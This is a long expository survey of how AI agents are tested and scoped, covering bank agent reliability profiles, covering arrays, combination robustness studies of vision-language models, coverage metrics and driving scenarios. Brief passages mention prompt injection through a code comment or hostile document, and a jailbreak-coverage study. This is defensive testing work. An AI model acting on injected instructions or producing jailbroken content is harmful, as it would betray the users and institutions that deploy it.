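A more detailed vocabulary comes from a working draft of September 2026 by MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. US banking regulators had excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk that April, which left banks without a common way to describe what their agents may do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a document for each deployed agent that states the limits within which it works reliably.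 For a deployment *D*, the scope of the claim is

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

Here *T* is the agent's autonomy tier, *O* its ODD, *A*⁺ the classes of action it may take, *A*⁻ the classes it may not, and *C* its control envelope (the safeguards around the agent). These letters have different meanings in the product of context, task, action and fault.

One of their examples is a coding agent at a bank. It works at the third of five autonomy tiers, where an agent carries out multi-step tasks but a person approves every material action. Its ODD is a specific group of internal software services, with their code, tests and review process. It may read and analyse code, draft changes and submit them for review. It may not merge changes into the main code, deploy software, alter access controls or read passwords and other secrets. The controls are human approval of every merge, an access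 token with minimal rights and a complete log.

Task and context share the ODD axis in this scheme, and faults have no axis. Testers introduce faults through the scenarios, which should include failures of tools, data and networks. The profile also has "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good average performance can't offset. If the coding agent attempts a catastrophic action during testing, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the agent writes code.

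The coding agent's claim lasts one month, or until the bank makes a material change to the model, tools or controls. An invalidation list sets out which changes void a profile and which require only partial retesting. Adding a more consequential class of action or removing a critical control ordinarily voids the profile.

Each axis also has an assurance level. At level 1 the institution describes the deployment from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. The institution tests it at level 2, and an independent assessor does so at level 3. The overall level is the minimum of the four:

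*L* = min(*L*_T, *L*_O, *L*_A, *L*_C).

The overall level is 1 if the bank has only described the agent's ODD, even if an assessor has verified the agent's autonomy, actions and controls. This rule prevents strong results on three axes from obscuring a weak result on the fourth. In the terms used for the refund agent, a level 1 profile defines an operating envelope but provides no test evidence for a validated envelope.

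The level depends on who ran the tests, though, not on how many combinations they covered. Two profiles can both be at level 3 even if one rests on a handful of scenarios and the other on thousands. To see the difference, a reader has to check the coverage record, which should show which conditions testers included and where the gaps are.

### Counting the possible profiles

The vocabulary is short. It has 5 autonomy tiers, 52 use cases in financial services, 12 classes of action and 55 controls, which makes 124 entries. If every class of action is either permitted or prohibited, and every control is either present or absent, the number of different scopes it can express is

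5 × 52 × 2¹² × 2⁵⁵ ≈ 3.8 × 10²².

This count still omits part of the ODD, because each use case also varies by the customers it serves, the sensitivity of its data, the severity of a failure and the jurisdiction. With only three values for each of these four factors, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁴.

Some of the combinations make no sense. For example, an agent in the lowest tier can't act, so it can't have permission to move money. Sixteen of the controls apply only to multi-agent systems or to platforms for building agents, and excluding them reduces the first total to about 5.9 × 10¹⁷.

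Nobody has to test all 3.8 × 10²² possible claims that the vocabulary can express. Each profile describes one deployment, so a bank with 100 agents needs 100 profiles.

Hsu and colleagues add that controls in practice come in a small number of standard bundles for each layer of the system, but they don't say how many. If each of the six layers had three bundles, there would be 3⁶ = 729 control envelopes instead of 2⁵⁵, and the vocabulary would express about 776 million scopes. Banks could then compare their agents more easily, because more agents would have the same controls.

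This reply is correct about the vocabulary, and the refund agent shows how much a deployment can gain from it. The shop's table had 259,200 cells, partly because it allowed for every subset of six tools. A profile would fix the agent's tools, which removes a factor of 64 and leaves 4,050 cells. If the shop wrote a separate profile for each jurisdiction, each would contain 1,350 cells. A hundred copies of the agent, each running one test a minute, could cover every cell of one profile in 14 minutes.

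But a large vocabulary makes it harder to reuse evidence. Hsu and colleagues want each deployed combination of capabilities to have its own profile, even if someone has already assessed its parts, because the setting and the way the parts work together can change how the agent fails. They report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents. If each built one agent and each profile lasted a month, the bank would need 240,000 profiles a year. Software could produce most of those at level 1, where nobody runs the agent.

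### What still varies inside one profile

The 1,350 cells cover only the factors that the shop listed. Within each cell, customers can write anything, and the agent can make its calls in any order. Similarly, the coding agent's profile fixes the services it works on, but not what its users will ask for, which tests are already failing, or whether someone has hidden an instruction in a code comment.

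Hsu and colleagues call the test plan that follows from the four axes "complete", meaning that it specifies the scenario, the permitted actions, the evidence and the criteria for passing. They list the kinds of scenario it should include, such as difficult tasks, requests outside the agent's domain, outdated data, hostile inputs and slow handovers to staff. They don't say which of these should occur together, so a tester could include every kind once and never find out how the agent handles a hostile document while a tool is failing.

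Agents can also combine their actions. If one agent has permission to retrieve data, a second to prepare a transaction and a third to submit it, together they can make a payment that none of them could make alone. Hsu and colleagues therefore want testers to treat such a group as one system and record the combined action in its profile, rather than only listing each agent's permissions.

Even the autonomy tier can change while the software stays the same. The coding agent's tier requires a person to approve each material action, and Hsu and colleagues count this only if the approvals are genuine. They look for reviewers who take time and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. If the log shows people approving everything by reflex, the profile would be wrong and the agent would belong in the next tier up, where it handles whole tasks and asks for help when it needs it.

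### Open domains and open platforms

Hsu and colleagues expect their first list of 52 use cases to grow. They call the ODD an open set, unlike the other three axes. Only the form of an ODD can be standard, so two banks that both write "complaint handling" may mean different products, customers and data. Their profiles would look alike, but evidence from one bank would not automatically apply at the other.

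It is also hard to test whether an agent notices that it has left its domain, because the tasks outside that domain are as open-ended as those of a general-purpose model. In one example, an agent for market research should refuse to help with margin calls, which are demands for more collateral from an investor. Testers can check that refusal and many others, but they have to choose a sample of the tasks outside the domain.

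The difficulty is greatest on platforms where employees build their own agents. In July 2026, the payments company Stripe described a platform of this kind that connects to more than 1,000 skills and tools, from which the agent picks the ones that seem to suit each request. A session that used five out of 1,000 could have any of about 8.25 trillion possible sets. Sessions can also be long, and one recently reached 932 turns. Employees had built over 4,000 agents with an earlier tool, and Stripe found them increasingly hard to monitor and maintain.

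Hsu and colleagues call the ODD of such a platform "open by construction" and conclude that a single ordinary profile for it would be too broad to mean anything. They propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets upper limits for every agent the platform hosts. An agent must pass a defined check before exceeding a stated level of autonomy, and it may not use classes of action outside a fixed set or reach data outside its authorised context. The platform's software must enforce these limits and keep a permanent record of what each session could do.

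Such limits can't just be a list of permissions. Under one of Stripe's rules, an employee who is entitled to see the data of two unrelated customers must not combine it in a single analysis, so the platform has to check what else is already in the session.

A ceiling is a claim about every session, so a single counterexample refutes it. Testers can search for counterexamples, but they can't try all 8.25 trillion sets of tools, so Hsu and colleagues base the claim mainly on the design of the controlling software. Dijkstra recommended a similar approach for the multiplier. It is more promising for the controlling software than for the language model, because engineers wrote that software and can inspect its logic.

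However, the claim covers only containment. For the refund agent, a platform could guarantee that no payment exceeds 100 euros, but not that each payment goes to the right customer. The ceiling also concentrates risk, because each hosted agent's own profile relies on the platform's, so one breach of the ceiling invalidates them all.

### When the model changes

A bank's profile also depends on a model that someone else may update. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a vendor releases a new version of the model behind a payment agent. The change matches an entry on the invalidation list, so the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

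Suspending the profile makes sense even if the new model is better overall, because it may still be worse at a particular job. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading how well passages of text answered search queries. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as human assessors in 55.8% of cases on a 2019 test set, while its successor, GPT-5 Mini, did so in only 35.6%. With more elaborate instructions, the same change of model raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

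The effect of the update depended on the instructions, so model version is another factor that interacts with the rest. A shop can't infer from a vendor's general results how well its own instructions will work. Yu and colleagues also found that when Google's Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5, agreement rose overall, but the new version got 5.7% of the cases wrong that the old one had graded correctly.

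The shop could retest less if it could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in small open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can read, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text more often helped. No measure was best for every update, and most require access to the model's internal values, which a shop that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only a limited one.

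An invalidation list works only if the institution knows that something has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers can alter a hosted model, its safety rules or the computers that run it without announcing a new version. They cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. In their own small trial, a database function that the same model wrote passed every test on one day and failed a security-related test on the next. They suspect an unannounced change, though the model's ordinary randomness could also explain the result.

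The expiry date gives some protection against unannounced changes. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a profile lapses automatically after a set number of days unless the institution reasserts or revalidates it with fresh information. With a shorter period, the shop would catch such changes sooner, but it would have to run its 1,350 cells and judge the results more often.

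## Testing interactions of a few factors instead of every combination

The shop can retest after every change only if the number of tests is small. Combinatorial testing, which software engineers have used for decades, keeps the number small by not running every cell. It relies on the observation that a few conditions are enough to trigger most bugs. If the refund agent fails whenever a customer writes in French and a tool times out, one test with both conditions can reveal the problem, whatever the jurisdiction or type of request.

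A *t*-way interaction is a combination of values of *t* factors, whatever values the other factors take. "French" with "tool timeout" is a 2-way interaction, and 17,280 of the agent's 259,200 cells contain it. Testing any one of those cells covers the interaction. The same test also covers 65 other pairs, since twelve factors form 66 pairs. The whole table contains only 668 pairs of values. A covering array of strength *t* is a set of tests in which every *t*-way interaction appears at least once.

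### A covering array for four factors

The agent's four context factors have three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Language | Customer type | Channel | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | guest | web chat | EU |
| 2 | English | registered | email | US |
| 3 | English | business | phone | UK |
| 4 | Spanish | guest | email | UK |
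| 5 | Spanish | registered | phone | EU |
| 6 | Spanish | business | web chat | US |
| 7 | French | guest | phone | US |
| 8 | French | registered | web chat | UK |
| 9 | French | business | email | EU |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. No smaller set of tests could include every pair, because language and customer type alone have nine combinations and each test contains only one.

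An array of strength 2 does not have to include any particular combination of three values. These nine tests include 36 of the 108 3-way interactions, and none of them tests a French business customer on the phone. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, gives a similar array for an online payment system and warns that it may miss a failure that needs three or four particular values. Testers could need all 81 tests to be sure of finding such a failure.

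### How a greedy generator builds an array

Testers normally use software to construct covering arrays. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) describes the main approaches. A generator called AETG adds one test at a time. It keeps a list of the interactions that no test covers yet, searches for a test that covers as many of them as possible, removes the covered interactions from the list, and repeats until the list is empty.

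For the four context factors, the list starts with 54 pairs. Suppose the generator begins with an English-speaking guest on web chat in the EU, which covers six of them. If the next test changed only the channel and the jurisdiction, it would repeat the pair "English, guest" and cover five new pairs. Changing the customer type as well would cover six new pairs, so the generator chooses that test instead. In large problems, finding the best possible test takes too long, so AETG uses a good one.

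A test with random values has a one in nine chance of containing any given pair. If *u* pairs are still missing, random tests cover *u*/9 of them on average, so at least one possible test must cover that many or more. A generator that always matches the average, rounded up, reduces the 54 missing pairs to 48, then 42, then 37, and finishes after at most 21 tests. Carefully chosen tests can do much better, since the array of nine covers all 54 pairs.

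Another family of generators, which includes NIST's free tool ACTS, starts with a few factors and adds the others one at a time, with extra tests for any interactions still missing.

Keeping the list becomes difficult at higher strengths, since 54 three-valued factors have more than 18 billion 6-way interactions. Sarkar and Colbourn found that random tests do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones at the start, when almost no interactions have been covered. They therefore generate the early tests at random, then search carefully only for tests that cover the remaining interactions.

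Test generators can produce impossible combinations. If a generator puts a tool timeout in a test where the agent has no tools, nobody can run that test, and any pair that appears only there goes untested. Generators accept rules that forbid such combinations, but the rules make the search harder. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of on-off switches. For these systems, finding the smallest array that covers all pairs is easy when every pair can occur, but it becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method stays fast on all large cases.

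### How many tests an array needs

A test set of strength *t* needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest factor sizes, because those factors have that many combinations and each test contains only one of them. The refund agent's largest factors are the type of request (10 values), the fault condition (5) and the four context factors (3 each), so it needs at least 10 × 5 = 50 tests for strength 2, 150 for strength 3 and 450 for strength 4.

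There is also an upper bound. For *k* factors with *v* values each, let *m* be the number of t-way interactions, which is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *k* factors, multiplied by *v*ᵗ. A covering array exists with about

*N* = ln *m* / ln(*v*ᵗ / (*v*ᵗ − 1))

tests. To see why, imagine *N* random tests. Each misses a given interaction with probability 1 − 1/*v*ᵗ, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ. Multiplying by *m* gives the average number of interactions that a random set of *N* tests misses. Once this average falls below one, some set must miss none.

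The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors because the formula contains only the logarithm of *m*. Twelve factors with three values each give 594 pairs of values, and about 55 tests are enough to cover them. For 120 such factors, about 95 tests are enough, while the number of full combinations rises from 531,441 to roughly 1.8 × 10⁵⁷.

The same reasoning, applied to the refund agent's unequal factors, shows that about 200 tests are enough to cover all pairs. The smallest array therefore has between 50 and about 200 tests. With twenty extra yes-or-no factors, testing every combination would take a hundred copies of the agent 5,000 years, but the lower bound for covering all pairs stays at 50 and the upper bound barely changes.

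Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, give an industrial example with 20 controls of ten settings each. These have 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair of settings for any two controls. Covering combinations of more factors takes more tests. Serra and colleagues print an array of six tests that covers all pairs for ten switches, whereas the array in *Combinatorial Software Testing* that covers all triples has 13.

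### How many conditions a software bug needs

A covering array of strength 2 or 3 is useful only if few bugs need more conditions than that to trigger them. NIST researchers began to investigate this in 1999, when pairwise testing was already popular. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists the systems examined: medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and a module of TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions. Researchers planted the bugs in the TCAS module, but those in the other five had arisen naturally.

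The medical data came from 15 years of product recalls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) illustrates a 2-way interaction with one device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The most complicated failure in the recalls required four conditions at once: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

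In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures in the NASA database. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. For the web server, the corresponding shares were roughly 40%, 70% and almost 90%. For the medical devices, testing all pairs of values could have detected 97% of the defects, testing all triples 99%, and testing all combinations of four 100%. No failure in any of the systems required a combination of more than six values.

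The way ordinary code is structured gives a reason to expect failures to depend on only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues show a program that reaches a faulty line only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A bug behind more nested checks would need more conditions, but programmers seldom nest many checks.

The studies are weaker evidence for a general law. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and recall records contain only failures that somebody noticed, so a bug that needs eight unusual conditions is unlikely to appear in them. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all 4-way to 6-way interactions as "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason!"

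*Combinatorial Software Testing* reports on ten projects at six companies in which two teams tested the same application, one with its usual methods and the other with a pairwise tool. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, heads a company that sells such a tool. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide larger and more independent support in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They compared 295,624 test suites on open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects bugs.

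To rely on a covering array for an AI system, the shop has to accept five assumptions:

- it knows the factors that matter
- it can divide each factor into a few values without hiding failures inside one of them
- failures depend on few factors at a time
- somebody can judge whether a result is right
- one run of a test is informative.

### Choosing factors for a learned model

An early experiment with machine learning shows how much depends on the choice of factors. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to read upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions the image falls into when a second network compresses it into a few numbers.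 For each rotated image, they checked whether every pair of its factor values had occurred together in a training image.

At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the covered images correctly but only 18% of the uncovered ones. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%. Missing pairs therefore help predict which images will be difficult. But the network can also fail on covered images. At 90 degrees, it classified only 21% of them correctly.

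The result also depended on including the 25 regions as a factor. Without it, the relation between coverage and errors disappeared, because rotating an image barely changes the remaining factors. Cody and colleagues knew their factors had to detect rotation because they had rotated the images themselves, but a shop whose agent has trouble with photographs may not know what its factors need to detect.

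In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Katragadda, Cody and colleagues used interactions of up to six factors to choose training data instead of tests. On six small data sets, they prioritised examples with combinations missing from the labelled data. Their strongest method, which also used the model's uncertainty, gave the best result in six trials, while an existing method in which several models vote was best in seven. Both experiments used tidy tables or small images, where a researcher can name the factors in advance.

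Dividing a factor into values raises a separate problem. Li and colleagues, whose criticism Cody and colleagues report, argue that the cells of such a grid contain few natural inputs and many adversarial ones, which are inputs altered to fool the model. Li and colleagues also denied that coverage is related to errors on natural inputs. The digit experiment is evidence against that denial, but it doesn't answer the point about adversarial inputs. A tester can cover a cell with an ordinary image without testing an altered image in the same cell.

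### Predicting combinations from pairs

If failures depend on only a few factors, results for pairs of factors should help predict results for larger combinations. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tested this on five trained models. Four processed images: handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes and traffic signs. The fifth predicted whether two questions mean the same thing. Arif and colleagues altered the inputs, for example by blurring a picture or adding typing errors to a sentence, at strengths from 0 (no change) to 5.

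Three kinds of alteration, each with six strengths including zero, make 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 use a single alteration, 75 use two and 125 use all three. Arif and colleagues ran the 91 combinations with at most two alterations and predicted the results for the other 125.

The simplest way to predict a model's success rate after several alterations is to multiply its rates for each one. If a model is right on 90% of inputs after one alteration and on 80% after another, and the effects are independent, it should be right on 72% after both. A third independent alteration with a rate of 70% would lower this to 50.4%. A statistical test on the pairs shows whether independence is plausible. Since it often isn't, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on the results for single alterations and pairs.

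Over broad sets of combinations, the predicted accuracy was on average within 7 percentage points of the true accuracy, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. Predictions were worse where all three alterations were strong. The forest was not trained on any results from that region, and its largest error there was about 11 points. Errors were similar in size across all 1,296 combinations of four alterations, although the training results came from only 171 of them.

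This supports the assumption that few factors matter, at least for average accuracy under graded alterations. Arif and colleagues say the method may go wrong if three or more alterations interact in ways that testing pairs doesn't reveal, and they suggest using part of the budget to test triples. They consider coarse strength levels good enough for most purposes, but exclude adversarial attacks, which can't be divided into meaningful levels.

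A shop also needs to know which requests will fail. An accuracy of 99% under some combination is reassuring if the other 1% of requests fail under every combination, and less reassuring if different requests fail under each one.

### What reduced test suites miss

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested individual requests under every combination of a set of conditions, then checked what smaller test suites would have missed. They took 1,500 questions about photographs, such as how long ultimate frisbee has been an official sport. They altered each photograph in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typing errors, neighbouring keys, confusions typical of scanned text, spacing and capital letters), with four strengths for each alteration.

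Each question therefore had 20 altered photographs, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two, which makes 441 inputs with the unaltered version. Four vision-language models answered all of them, producing 2.6 million responses.

In one case, the model still answered "black" when the photograph was slightly blurred or when the question contained mild scanning errors, but it answered "brown" when both were present. The model had passed all 40 tests with a single alteration and all 25 combinations of two full-strength alterations, but it failed on four milder combinations of blur and scanning errors.

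| Model | Questions that pass every single alteration | Of these, fail under some combination | Also pass the 25 strongest combinations | Of these, fail under another combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 89 (61%) | 97 | 41 (42%) |
| LLaVA | 550 | 117 (21%) | 475 | 42 (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 155 (29%) | 448 | 63 (14%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 170 (26%) | 551 | 63 (11%) |

On questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each alteration alone, fewer than 0.6% of their responses to combinations of alterations were wrong, but these errors affected more than a quarter of the questions. Reporting only the average would have made the models look almost perfectly robust.

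Testing at full strength does not cover milder conditions. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger typing error may fall on a different word and not include the milder one. They also tried all 100 combinations in which both alterations had equal strength. Of the questions that the Qwen models passed there, 7% to 8% failed in other combinations. Inputs with the same strength label therefore differed in ways that mattered, which violates the assumption about dividing factors into values.

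The models have 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Wan and Wang note that larger models could give different percentages. The experiment is better evidence about test suites than about the robustness of current AI.

### Two factors or four

Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays. They described each combination by four factors: the kind of image alteration, its strength, the kind of text alteration and its strength. These factors have 5, 4, 5 and 4 possible values, and an array of 25 tests covers every pair of values from different factors. They built 64 such arrays and compared them with other ways to use 25 tests on each question.

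| Choice of 25 tests | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays, on average | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that broke other models first | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than chance, but the best of the 64 still found fewer affected questions than starting with the strongest alterations. An array gives all values equal weight, while the other two rules use knowledge of which values are dangerous. The last rule is the most effective, but it requires first testing other models on every combination. Wan and Wang estimate that collecting those results takes about 330,000 to 420,000 model calls. Using them on a new model takes 10,000 to 13,000 calls for 300 questions.

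The arrays missed failures because many of the failures depended on all four factors. "Slight blur with moderate scanning errors" specifies two kinds of alteration and two strengths, so it is a 4-way interaction when inputs are described by these factors. A 25-test array contains only one in 16 of the 4-way combinations.

Suppose the testers had instead used two factors, the choice of altered photograph and the choice of altered wording, each with 20 values. The same failure would then be a 2-way interaction, and pairwise testing would be certain to include it. But covering all pairs of values would take 20 × 20 = 400 tests, which is every combination, so pairwise testing would save nothing.

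The number of factors involved in a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester describes the conditions. In conventional software, the settings and input fields suggest a natural way to divide the conditions into factors. The refund agent's tools do too, since each is either available or not, but the ways a customer can write suggest one much less clearly. A claim that an AI system passed "all pairwise tests" means little without the list of factors.

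Failures also clustered on particular questions. About a fifth of the questions that had passed every alteration on its own failed under two or more combinations. If the same share of questions had failed at random, fewer than 5% of the questions would have failed more than once. The question was therefore a factor with 1,500 values, and the covering arrays left it out because Wan and Wang ran each array on every question. The shop cannot run an array on every message that a customer might send.

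### Judging a test and repeating it

A covering array specifies inputs but not correct answers, so combinatorial testing also needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. In *M3-Test*, questions had short reference answers, and a language model judged responses that did not match them exactly. Wan and Wang later reviewed 71 failures on which a question's status depended. They upheld 57 and found four answers that the judge should have accepted. Of the other ten, six involved inconsistencies and four had problems with the input or the question's eligibility.

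Testers can avoid some of the work by altering an input in a way that should not change the answer. The correct response to a blurred photograph is the same as to the original if a person can still see what it shows. Two reviewers checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning. The shop could similarly take a refund request that its staff have already decided, translate it into French, and expect the same decision.

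That approach works only for factors that ought to make no difference. If the array changes the jurisdiction from the EU to the US, the customer's rights change, and the correct refund may change with them. Someone then has to work out the right result for each new combination, or check only general rules, such as never paying twice. Staff can judge the 50 or more tests in the shop's pairwise array by hand, which would be impractical for all 259,200 combinations.

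The last assumption, that one run is informative, is doubtful for a learned system. Cody and colleagues point out that such a system's failures may not recur when testers repeat the same combination. If the refund agent fails 10% of the time when a document contains hostile text, a single test of that condition has a 90% chance of passing.

Wan and Wang reran every recorded failure of the two Qwen models. About 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. This is good evidence that the gaps in their table are real. But they had set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness. Results will be less repeatable for an agent that varies its wording and consults live databases.

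### Coverage inside the model

Testers who can't list the right factors, such as language or channel, might instead measure how much of the neural network their tests exercise. Researchers have proposed ways to do this since 2017. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of the network's units that respond above some threshold to at least one test. Other measures count combinations of active units, which are similar to the combinations of factor values in a covering array.

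*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods. The methods assume that tests which exercise more of a network are more likely to reveal errors, but Guo and colleagues list the connection between coverage and finding errors as an open problem. Wan and Wang cite a 2020 study in which raising neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more defects, and they judge their own suites by the failures found. Arif and colleagues add that tests written to raise neuron coverage often look unnatural. A suite can therefore score well by including strange inputs without testing conditions that the system will meet.

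Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to make internal coverage more relevant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. They gave a model 100 harmful prompts, recorded the activity in its middle layers and extracted the 64 main directions along which that activity varied. They treated each direction as a safety concept. One of their six measures is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of concepts that occur together in at least one test.

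To compare the new measures with neuron coverage, Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to sets of harmful ones. Harmless prompts don't help test for jailbreaks, so adding them should leave coverage unchanged. Across three models, the average of five neuron-level measures rose by 22% on one set and by 43% on another. The new measures rose by less than 1% on the first set. When they added successful jailbreaks to the second set instead, the new measures rose by 18% and the neuron-level ones by 13%.

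A team that used neuron coverage to decide when to stop testing could therefore raise its score with irrelevant prompts. The new measures are harder to inflate, but they depend on the 100 prompts that define the concepts. If none of those prompts involve financial fraud, the 64 directions may not reflect it. Testers still have to decide in advance what kinds of harm to look for, even if they no longer list the values of each factor.

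The pair measure also depends on its threshold. On one set of prompts, the original suite already covered almost every pair in the Qwen model, so better suites could score only slightly higher. In the other two models, it covered fewer than half of the pairs. Wei and colleagues offer a way to set the threshold separately for each model.

### Many factors or many values

Covering arrays largely solve the problem of having many known factors with few values each. If the shop added conversation length and the presence of a photograph to its twelve factors, the lower bound would still be 50 tests for covering all pairs and 150 for covering all triples. Either way, the tests could miss a failure that involves a larger combination of factors.

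Adding values to a large factor, however, can greatly increase the number of tests, because the minimum is the product of the sizes of the largest factors. Suppose the shop replaced its ten types of request with 1,000 real customer messages. With five fault conditions, it would need at least 5,000 tests to cover every pair and at least 15,000 to cover every triple. If customers can write anything, there is no limit to the number of possible messages or to the number of tests needed. A developer that offers a model for any task can therefore test every language with every fault, but not every task with every fault.

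Testers can sort messages or tasks into groups and cover the groups, as the shop did with its ten types of request. But they must again assume that one example represents its whole group, and results in *M3-Test* varied too much from question to question for that assumption to be safe.

Higher strength does not help with a factor that nobody has listed. In *M3-Test*, suites that used only three of the five kinds of image alteration and three of the five kinds of text alteration exposed, on average, about three fifths of the affected questions for the Qwen models. Wan and Wang could measure the shortfall because they had also run the other alterations, but the shop has no such check for factors missing from its list.

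## How self-driving vehicles are validated by scenario

Makers of self-driving cars cannot be sure they have listed every factor either, but their problem is narrower than the shop's because a car has one task and engineers can measure most of what surrounds it. Still, the factors combine in far more ways than anyone can test. Proving a car safe by distance driven alone would take an impractical number of kilometres, so engineers organise much of their testing around scenarios.

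The German research project PEGASUS developed a systematic method for this, which *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a response to the impracticality of distance-based testing. Work in this line describes scenarios at three levels:

- A functional scenario tells in words what happens.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each parameter a range.
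- A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter, so that a simulator can run it.

### One cut-in, from a sentence to three million runs

A functional scenario might read: "On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car." Experts can discuss this sentence, but a simulator cannot run it. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper et al., 2022) points out that a description in words does not determine a single quantitative scenario. The sentence fits both a car that drifts across 50 metres ahead and one that swerves in 5 metres ahead.

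To turn the sentence into a logical scenario, engineers choose parameters, ranges and the steps at which to test. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | Step | Values | Runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60–130 km/h | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| How much slower the other car is | 0–50 km/h | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–50 m | 5 | 10 | 480 |
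| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 1 | 5 | 2,400 |
| How hard the other car then brakes | 0–8 m/s² | 2 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Friction coefficient of the road | 0.2–1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Distance from the other car to the next one ahead | 10–100 m | 10 | 10 | 600,000 |
| Relative speed of the car behind | −20 to +20 km/h | 10 | 5 | 3,000,000 |

In one concrete scenario, the automated car travels at 100 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h, with a 20-metre gap between them and a lane change that takes 3 seconds. The gap closes at about 5.6 metres a second. If neither car changes speed, about 3 metres remain when the lane change ends, and the cars collide 0.6 seconds later.

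At half a minute per run, a hundred simulators running in real time would finish all three million runs in about ten days. That is feasible for one manoeuvre, but the table leaves out rain, darkness and bends in the road. The steps are also coarse, and halving all eight would raise the total to about 391 million runs, which would take the same simulators nearly four years. *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* (Hungar, 2021) starts from a finite number of logical scenarios, but each contains infinitely many concrete ones if a parameter varies continuously.

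Some of these combinations are physically impossible. A car can't decelerate faster than roughly the road's friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s², which rules out 10 of the 25 pairs of braking and friction and cuts the total to 1.8 million. This exclusion rests on mechanics, whereas the shop had to guess whether an order record could go stale without a lookup tool.

Physical parameters also have an order. If the car can handle a cut-in at 20 metres, it can probably handle one at 30 metres if nothing else changes. Testers can then search for the gap at which the car begins to fail, and with ten possible gaps, four well-chosen runs are enough to find it. This assumes that a larger gap never makes the situation harder, which would be false if the car's camera recognised a nearby car but missed one farther away.

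### Choosing which runs to make

Some engineers take their scenarios from recorded traffic. De Gelder and colleagues want to build a database of all relevant scenarios that an automated vehicle must handle in the real world, and derive tests from it. Another project, reviewed in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, extracted vehicle movements from urban recordings and used a clustering algorithm to group similar movements. The groups show common types of scenario and recordings that repeat each other.

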